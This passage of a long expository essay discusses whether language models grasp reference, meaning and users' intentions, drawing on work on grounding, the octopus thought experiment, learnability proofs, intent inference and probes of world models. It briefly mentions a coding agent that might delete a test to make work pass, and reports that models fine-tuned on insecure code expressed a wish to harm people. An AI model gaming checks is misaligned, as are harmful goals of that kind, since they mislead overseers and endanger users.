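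This reply works better for "prime number" than for "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there would have said everything about their liquid that people on Earth said about water, yet the two groups were talking about different substances. Relations among words therefore cannot alone determine what the words refer to.

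### Borrowed reference

Perhaps the learner doesn't have to establish the connection to the world herself. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student named Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing about anybody, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because the proof was Gödel's.

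Luke's only information about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, "Peano" in Luke's message would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Since the message is false, something else must determine whom the name refers to. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke can refer to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false when she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

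A model learns from text that this same community wrote. The history of its words connects them to things, and that may be enough for the words to refer to those things, even if the model has no access to the history. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with an imagined person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. If he learned to hold conversations and wrote "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he was using words as they do.

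Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that models' words refer. Belonging to a speech community may require an intention to use words as its other members do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises this objection, noting that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this theory of reference, thought a speaker needed such an intention to borrow a name. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the requirement cannot be very demanding, since small children refer to things without ever thinking about speech communities, but they leave open whether a model can meet it.

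Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", for which they find five uses:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word with | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Something in the world | A dog |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system | A mental image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words | "Pet" and "furry" |
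| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes it to mean | Two people checking that they mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | Stored information | A database entry about dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that a model's words have meaning of their own only if they have referential grounding, a connection to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed grounding words in sensory experience, but the paper argues that linking a word to a mental image doesn't explain what makes the image about anything. It concludes that some text-only models do achieve referential grounding, especially after training on human feedback, and that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

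But this answers only the question about reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly set communicative intent aside, and they do not claim that a model with grounded words understands anything. The programmer would benefit more from communicative grounding, in which two people keep track of each other's intentions and ask when something is unclear.

### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make an argument that bears directly on intentions. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, which is a set of pairs

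(e, i)

where e is an expression and i is an intent. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A listener does this by combining what the words conventionally mean with her knowledge of the situation and her guesses about the speaker. One of their examples, from the psychologist Herbert Clark, is the advice "Never ask two China trips to the same party". She has to work out that a China trip is here a person who has recently been to China.

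Pretraining gives a model only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn which intents go with them. They illustrate this with a story.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

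The octopus can pass for B while A only wants to chat about her day, because its replies just need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it notices that her message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B usually answered with praise, so it praises the catapult. A is satisfied only because she assumes a person wrote the reply and interprets it accordingly. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help her, and she would realize that it is not B if she survived the attack.

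When Bender and Koller put a similar emergency to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" But by 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière remark, language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to fail because people constantly come up with new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Their prediction was wrong about what text-trained systems can write.

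They could respond that even a perfect answer about the catapult means nothing until A interprets it. But if no answer could count as evidence against their argument, the argument no longer predicts anything A would notice. Her chances against the bear depend on whether the advice suits her purpose.

The octopus also has worse evidence than a language model. It reads messages between two people who both know what a rope is and have no reason to explain it. A model is trained on knot manuals, children's encyclopedias and novels in which the narrator explains why someone wants a rope. This difference in content matters, though Bender and Koller consider the amount of text irrelevant. They say a learner cannot reconstruct intents without some way to form and test hypotheses about them. Written conversations offer one, since people often correct each other with replies like "No, I meant the other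 file." If a model predicted a satisfied reply instead, training adjusts it. Jacob Andreas has developed the related idea that a model may learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps it predict what they write.

Bender and Koller also appeal to the way children learn language. They cite evidence that toddlers need joint attention to learn words, and an observation that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German. Some autistic children have learned English or formal Arabic largely from screens, so the pattern does not hold for every child, but they had more than words to learn from because they could see what the characters were doing.

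Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than people sometimes assume. They grant that a system can learn something about meaning if its training data includes information about intents, such as records of which replies in a dialogue succeeded. Post-training on human preferences provides such information, so the argument applies to a pretrained model but much less to the assistant built from it. They also say that intents can concern abstract worlds such as computer file systems. A coding agent can open, change and run the files that the programmer is talking about, so it has access to what the words refer to, unlike the octopus in their story.

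### What can a reader learn from true statements?

Bender and Koller give a second thought experiment about computer code. A model reads all the valid Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then has to say what a new program outputs. The programs don't include their outputs, so the task looks impossible. But, as the two acknowledge, programmers also publish tests like the three that failed in the programmer's project. A typical line might be

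assert double(3) == 6

Programmers write tests that they expect to pass, so a reader who sees a test checking that double(3) equals 6 can infer that it does. Bender and Koller reply that a human developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such tests.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) investigates how much a perfect learner could learn from assertions like this. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a correct answer. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a representation of each expression. Comparing two representations must be enough to tell whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur.

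The first theorem shows that the learner can always succeed if the language gives an expression the same value wherever it appears, as arithmetic does with "2 + 6". To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, then uses that string's position as the representation. Expressions with the same value therefore get the same representation.

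The second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can depend on context, as with "x" in a program or "she" in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of such languages for which no learner can succeed. Each language has a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Its programs contain a function leq() that checks whether some number n, different in each program, is smaller than M. The learner has to find out when leq() has the same value as True.

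Suppose M is infinite. The learner queries various values of n, and each time the answer is that the two expressions are equal. It has to stop eventually, so say the largest value it tries is 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, so it must produce the same representations in both cases. But at n = 2,000, the expressions are equal if M is infinite and different if M is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong about one of the two languages.

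The proof is valid, but its assumptions are demanding. The learner must never make a mistake, even about arbitrarily large numbers, and must know nothing about M in advance. If n had an upper limit, the learner could find the answer by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The proof also doesn't show that the learner fails because it lacks contact with the world. A learner that could run the programs would face the same problem, because no finite number of runs can establish that M is infinite. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result probably holds for those languages.

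A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a more encouraging result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if it cannot be true without the other also being true, as "John has three cats" entails "John has at least two cats". The researchers assumed that writers follow a version of Grice's principles, balancing how much they tell the reader against the effort of writing it. Under this assumption, a writer who has already said that John has three cats has no reason to add that he has at least two.

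Under these assumptions, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with x followed by y, and p(x, end) is the probability that it consists only of x. On the right-hand side, the writer says y twice, so the second y adds nothing. The equation holds when y also adds nothing after x. A model that had learned the exact probabilities of all texts would therefore contain enough information to work out which sentences entail which, even if it had never observed the things they describe.

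Learning these probabilities by counting sentences would take far too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to learn them for four-word sentences, and ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. So a real model would have to generalise from shorter or similar texts.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on real language models. The test detected entailment well above chance across many collections of sentences, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Text does carry traces of which sentences follow from others, because of what writers are trying to do for their readers, but the theory had not adequately accounted for how often people write redundant things.

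### How much does a single sentence leave out?

A writer's purpose often depends on circumstances that the sentence does not mention. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how much a reader can recover without them. Let M now be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes everything except the utterance. The uncertainty about M that remains after reading U has two parts:

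H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part remains even for a listener who knows the context, and the second is what the context would resolve. If p is the probability that a reader with only the utterance recovers the intended meaning, and |M| is the number of possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the reader is right. Suppose the programmer types "can you sort this out?" and could equally well mean any of four things. The remaining uncertainty is two bits, and the formula gives a maximum of 25%, the same as guessing. More training cannot raise this limit.

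The two researchers tested the bound on 904,996 short Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and they did so in about a fifth of these lines. The researchers trained classifiers to recover the pronoun from the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. By their formula, the highest possible accuracy was about 93%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" got 85%, and the classifiers did not do much better. Three of the models had been trained on images as well as text, which made little difference.

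A second test used descriptions from a game in which people described one of three coloured chips so that a partner could pick it out. The meaning of "darkish red" depends partly on the other two chips. Without information about those chips, a system could get within a set distance of the intended colour at most 70% of the time, and all six models scored below that.

This is mainly a limit on what any reader can do with an isolated sentence, though Cheng and Cotterell present it as a limit on learning from text. A native speaker of Chinese who saw only one subtitle would face the same limit, and the models trained on images had no access to the scene either. Earlier conversation is also context, and an assistant usually has access to it. A coding agent can also read the project's documentation and change history. If those leave the programmer's meaning unclear, the agent can ask her.

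### What blind people know about seeing

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in 2020 that a full command of language requires perception, action and social interaction as well as text. They describe five increasingly broad sources of experience: a limited collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, action in a physical world, and social life with others. Each makes it possible to learn things that the previous ones leave out. For example, reading about a heavy suitcase doesn't convey how it feels to lift one, and a robot working alone in a warehouse can't practise persuading or reassuring people.

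People blind from birth show how much language can teach about a kind of experience they have never had. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. When she was about three, they told her to "look up", and she kept her head still and reached upwards, whereas blindfolded sighted children lifted their faces. For her, looking meant exploring with her hands, but she knew that it worked differently for other people. She would hold up an object for her mother to see from a distance, and hide it if her mother was not supposed to see it.

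Blind adults know about sight in some detail. In 2019, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were, including verbs for looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and for giving off light, such as "glow" and "sparkle". The two groups gave very similar answers. In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. Kim and colleagues concluded that talking with others teaches people how colour works more effectively than it teaches them the colours of particular things.

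These findings count against the idea that a person needs to see to understand what seeing does for others. It is less clear whether they apply to a text-only model. Kelli could touch, hear and move. She knew what it was like to find something out with her hands, and she could use that to understand what her mother did with her eyes. A text-only model has no other sense to draw on in this way.

### Does adding images help?

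In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some ratings covered properties such as how pleasant or familiar something is, and others covered how strongly people experience it through each sense or through actions with a part of the body, such as the hands or feet. The models' ratings were closest to people's on properties not tied to the senses or movement, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on properties related to vision.

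We would expect this pattern if text leaves out some of what bodies and senses provide, so it supports part of what Bisk and colleagues say. However, the ratings don't measure whether a model can tell what somebody wants. An error about how much people use their feet when they experience something could matter for a household robot, but it is unlikely to lead a coding agent to delete a test.

Evidence that images help models understand people's purposes is harder to find. Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported in January 2025 that leading models trained on images fell short of people in judging physical events, causes and other minds. The models could name the colours of stacked blocks in a picture but had trouble judging whether the stack would fall. These models are now out of date, but the result shows that a system can learn a lot from pictures without learning how the scenes in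 them work. The networks in Stojnić and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem with moving shapes.

### Thought before language

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, uses the 2025 study of stacked blocks to argue for a different way of building machines. He thinks intelligence begins with an ability to model the world and choose actions that serve one's goals, and that language then extends it. A mouse can work out how to reach food in a new place without any language, and infants understand some of other people's actions before they talk. By contrast, developers of language models train a system to predict data and hope that it will come to understand objects and people. He thinks this approach explains why the models' abilities are so uneven. In December 2025, for example, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult American mathematics contest for high school students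 but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Newer models may no longer show this gap.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues therefore use the language model only to translate a description into a probabilistic program, which represents a situation and the uncertainty about it. The program then computes what is likely to happen. In one experiment, the description was of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, and the question was whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if somebody bumped into it. The language model turned the description into a simulation, and running it several times predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier system that worked from pictures.

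Another prototype reads the results of team contests such as canoe races and judges how strong an athlete is or how hard he tried. If told that an athlete barely slept the night before, it adds tiredness to its model of the race. Its answers were closer to people's than those of a language model that reasoned in words alone. Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary. Cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code for many of the earlier models it builds on.

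If he is right, predicting text is a poor way to learn to reason reliably about people. But text may still contain the information needed to do so. In the canoe races, the prototype needed to assume that stronger athletes tend to put in more effort and that tired ones do worse, among other things. The language model had learned these assumptions from text and supplied them without a scientist writing them for each new case.

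## How could predicting text teach a system what writers want?

Pretraining pushes a language model to learn about people's purposes only if doing so helps it predict what they write. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that it does. What people write next depends on what they believe and what they are trying to achieve, so a system that can infer these from the first half of a document should predict the second half better.

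His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone thinks root vegetables are sentient, so a model's training data can't contain many such sentences. To continue the text plausibly, the model has to guess what else someone who believes this would believe.

Andreas describes writing as a chain. A person with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

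(B, D) → I → U

The training data contains only what people wrote, not their beliefs, desires or intentions. Andreas claims that language models still sometimes form rough, partial representations of these and use them to predict the rest of the text. He does not think a model as a whole has one consistent set of beliefs, because the people who wrote its training data disagree with one another.

### Why the user wants a shorter report

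The idea can take the form of an equation. Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation, and g a goal that the writer might have. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | g, x) · p(g | x)

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Each term is the probability of y if the writer has goal g, weighted by how likely that goal is given the text so far. By Bayes' theorem, this weight is proportional to p(x | g) · p(g), the probability that a writer with the goal would produce the text, multiplied by how common the goal is. The equation works equally well for types of writer. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same kind of inference to explain how a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

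Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten his report, and only two reasons are possible: he needs a summary for a busy boss, or the report has to fit a word limit. He then adds, "she only has two minutes."

| Goal | Probability before the remark | Probability of the remark given the goal | Product | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a boss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
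| Word limit | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.10 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.134. The remark makes the boss the much more likely explanation, even though the user never mentions a boss.

This changes what the model should predict. Suppose that replies to people who want a summary open with the report's main finding 80% of the time, while replies to people with a word limit do so 10% of the time and otherwise start with a trimmed first paragraph. Before the remark, the probability of opening with the main finding is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. After it, the probability is 0.73. If the reply does open that way, the model's loss on this choice falls from 1.17 to about 0.3, so training favours a model that takes account of the user's goal. A model might instead commit to the most likely goal and ignore the other, as *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary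 Sequences* (2023) describes, in which case it would predict 0.80.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could better predict what users wrote in real chatbot conversations when it was told what they wanted. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict users' messages. On conversations it had not trained on, its perplexity was 14.92, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens. When the researchers gave it a short summary of what the user wanted, its perplexity fell to 7.42. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the topic rather than the goal, because GPT-4o wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation.

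Some model behaviour also fits the equation closely. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) got Llama 3.1 to adopt personas, such as a narcissist, by showing it examples of the persona's answers and by changing its activations. They treated both methods as ways of raising the probability of the persona, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on held-out data. This doesn't show that the network calculates anything like the equation. The test also involved only two possibilities, the persona and everything else, while people's goals are rarely so easy to list.

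### Reasoning about what a speaker could have said

A user with a word limit is unlikely to mention that somebody has two minutes, because that would not help him get what he wants. The rational speech act model describes this kind of reasoning mathematically. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), present it as a way to formalise Grice's view that talking is purposeful.

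In the model, a speaker wants to convey some fact w and chooses an utterance u. A listener then works backwards from u to w:

Listener: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) · P(w)

Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp[α · log P_Lit(w | u)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P_Lit describes an imaginary literal listener, who assumes that u is true and reads nothing more into it. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this listener to infer w, and α sets how consistently she picks the best one.

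Suppose there are three people: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and she says the first. Two of the people have glasses, but if her friend were the one with the hat, "hat" would have identified him. With α = 1 and all three equally likely to be the friend, a speaker whose friend has both would say "glasses" only a third of the time, while one whose friend has only glasses would always say it. The listener therefore concludes that the friend is 75% likely to be the one with only glasses.

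People who play games like this one tend to share the intuition. When participants in one experiment divided $100 among the possible answers, their bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Real speakers use more words than the model assumes, and often say "glasses and no hat". Goodman and Frank also describe speakers who want to save effort, stick to a topic or be polite. A listener who doesn't know which of these goals a speaker has can infer it along with the meaning, much as the assistant infers why the user wants a shorter report.

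The rational speech act model describes people, and nobody builds its equations into a language model. But if writers choose their words roughly like this, learning something similar would help a system predict those words. "Roughly" matters because Merrill and colleagues made a comparable assumption about writers in their proof about entailment, and real text contained more redundancy than that assumption allowed.

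### The experiments behind the proposal

Andreas first tested his idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles did not identify their authors. After Andreas trained a small network to predict this text, a probe could identify the kind of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he started the network with the average activations for the first kind of author, it wrote like that kind of author 89% of the time. Learning to predict text had been enough to teach the network to distinguish kinds of author, though the artificial text contained little else to learn.

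He also drew on three earlier experiments with real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number among its activations predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, and setting this number high or low made the network write praise or complaints. But the number tracked the attitude a review expressed, so it could be the same for a sincere review and a paid one.

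A 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues found that models' activations encoded facts about objects in a story, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy. Andreas counts this as evidence about beliefs, but it may only show that the models kept track of the objects in the story.

The third experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them. It dropped below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained any of the answers. The models had apparently learned how both careful and careless people answer, and used the prompt to infer which kind of person was writing.

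### What newer models infer about people

Current models can sometimes identify who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates. It named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public, and the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. But Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all. Recognising a prolific writer is much easier than working out what a stranger is like, let alone what they want.

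In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 read 7,481 real conversations and guess seven traits of each user. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored better on five of the traits, including age and education. The model guessed too often that users were male, young and native speakers of English. It might have done better if the researchers had not turned off its reasoning mode to save money.

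The researchers also had three smaller models advise the users on questions such as what salary to ask for. The recommended salary varied by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but no significant difference between demographic groups exceeded $571. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than who the user was. A model that responds to the topic can easily seem to have inferred what the user is like.

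Probes can mislead in a similar way. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama 2's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without a language model, and it was 92 to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether Llama 2 represents its users.

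A programmer's age is little help in working out why she wants her tests to pass. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) test for goals more directly in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. By their definition, a model comprehends an intent if it responds the same way to different wordings of a request and differently to requests with different purposes. To get new wordings, they translated prompts through a series of languages and back into English. They then measured how much of the variation in a model's answers came from the purpose, from the wording, and from neither. Among five Llama and Gemma models, larger ones usually responded more to the purpose, but the improvement was uneven and often modest. The test also measures only consistency, so a model could pass it even if it answered every request for a summary with a poem.

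### What the text leaves open

If two goals make a text equally likely, the text is not evidence for one over the other. If the user had written only "shorter, please", and both kinds of user had been equally likely to write that, the probabilities would have stayed at 0.3 and 0.7. A con man tries to write what an honest adviser would write, so a model can predict his letters well without representing the difference between them. Representing it improves the model's predictions only on texts that also report what happened to the money, such as novels and court reports. Andreas warns that even with such evidence, a network may learn the wrong explanation if its training doesn't specify what to look for.

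Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that the words "people murder" occur together more often than "people breathe". They studied this problem in image captions and estimated that only 0.1% of those in LAION, a huge web collection, describe where things are relative to each other. Models trained on such captions were poor at spatial relations and counting. More data and larger models did not solve this, but asking people to write down the missing details helped.

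People probably leave obvious goals unstated too. A user who asks for a shorter report doesn't write that it should remain accurate, because nobody would think otherwise. In the rational speech act model, a listener can learn something from a speaker not mentioning a hat, but only by knowing what people would normally mention. A text-trained model has to learn what usually goes unsaid from the occasions when somebody does say it, perhaps in a complaint about a misleading summary.

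Some personal traits hardly show in what people say. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports that models were poor at judging how trusting a person is, since neutral conversation contains little evidence of this unless the person talks about something like doubt or betrayal.

A model's starting probabilities depend on who wrote its training text and what they wrote about. In the invented example, suppose the training text contains many students with word limits and few employees with busy bosses, so the model gives the boss a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.3. After the same remark, the probability of the boss is only 0.51. If the actual user works in an office, the model will be too unsure about him, even though its prior accurately reflects its training text. Andreas notes that all the experiments he cites are in English, and that models probably infer less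 about writers in languages with less text.

People also have reasons to misstate what they want. A job applicant may write that he is passionate about warehouse logistics even if he isn't, and a model trained on cover letters can correctly predict what he will write next without learning what he wants. His messages to his wife may be more informative, but fewer of them end up in training data.

### Predicting a writer and serving a reader

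A predictor that knew exactly what the user wanted could still be a bad assistant, because it reproduces the replies people would write, including poor ones. On TruthfulQA, larger models gave more wrong answers after the ordinary prompt, presumably because they had learned popular misconceptions better. A predictor that saw about a one-in-ten chance that the user had a word limit would also reply as though he had one about a tenth of the time. To help him, it should choose the reply that would be most useful given its uncertainty, such as a summary with an offer to trim the full report instead.

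Naous and colleagues found that models that were better assistants were worse at imitating users. Their own imitator also performed better when they trained it from a purely pretrained model rather than an instruction-tuned one. Predicting users and helping them appear to be separate roles that the same pretrained model can learn through further training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. This could explain why models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. The effect went away when the requests in the training data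 explicitly asked for insecure code, since a helpful person might write it too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains, and whether some of it comes from goals that do not belong to any character.

Many models are also better at recognising a good reply than at writing one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) tested models on questions that contain a false assumption. Most were much better at judging whether someone else's answer had rejected the assumption than at rejecting it in their own answers.

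## What do probes show about a model's representation of the world?

Understanding what someone wants requires some knowledge of the world they live in, as GPT-3.5's mistake about the transparent bag of popcorn showed. A world model is an internal representation that matches the structure of the domain the text describes and that the system uses to make predictions. Researchers look for such representations with probes and causal interventions.

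### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents where places are. She runs thousands of place names through the model and saves the activations at the last token of each name. This gives her a table A, with a row for each place and a column for each activation. A second table, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes. A linear probe is a set of weights W that predicts the second table from the first:

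Ŷ = AW

Each predicted latitude is thus a weighted sum of the activations for that place. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, chose the weights that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training places. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit patterns that hold only for those places, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The language model does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on places it was not trained on, and usually reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average.

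Gurnee and Tegmark collected 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. Linear probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted location with an R² of 0.91 on test items, and year of death with an R² of 0.84. For places within New York City, many of which are obscure, R² was only 0.36. Smaller models generally did worse. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly improved the predictions, so the model seems to encode this information linearly.

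### What a high score can hide

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could get a high score even if the model had no map. If the model's activations recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn a latitude for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. The probe would then have learned the map from the researcher's labels rather than from the model.

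To test whether a model represents more than a list of countries, researchers trained probes to predict the locations of places, leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16% when the probe had not seen the country. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. This is weak evidence that the model represents more than a list of countries.

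In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check called a control task. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have represented these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them well is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Researchers also train probes on untrained networks or, as Garg did, try to predict the property from the wording alone.

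A probe can pass all these checks and still detect information the model does not use. Causal interventions provide stronger evidence because they test whether the model uses the information, but they need controls too. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting the rest, and should have a different effect from a random edit.

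### A model that learned the board

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as "C5" and "D6", with no colours, rules or picture of a board.

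The network's top prediction broke the rules only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised the games.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. At best, a two-layer probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 25% or more wrong. But linear probes got at least 20% wrong. This left some doubt about the result, since a more complex probe can compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

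Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a single weighted sum of the activations cannot reliably give the colour. A linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

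Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used its representation of the board. They altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, against 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have been in the network's training data. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

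Later work has mostly confirmed these results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the linear representation even in a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and supports the idea that they learn the board. But the original network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. It may have learned shortcuts that work when few squares are left.

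### How much geography is in word associations?

The map in Llama 2 has not been confirmed as firmly as the Othello board, and recent work has changed how researchers interpret it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. He represented "Lake Victoria" by averaging the numbers for "lake" and "Victoria". He also used entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own list, so Lake Victoria and Queen Victoria have separate lists.

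The table compares these with two language models on places and people that have an entity vector.

| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
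| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

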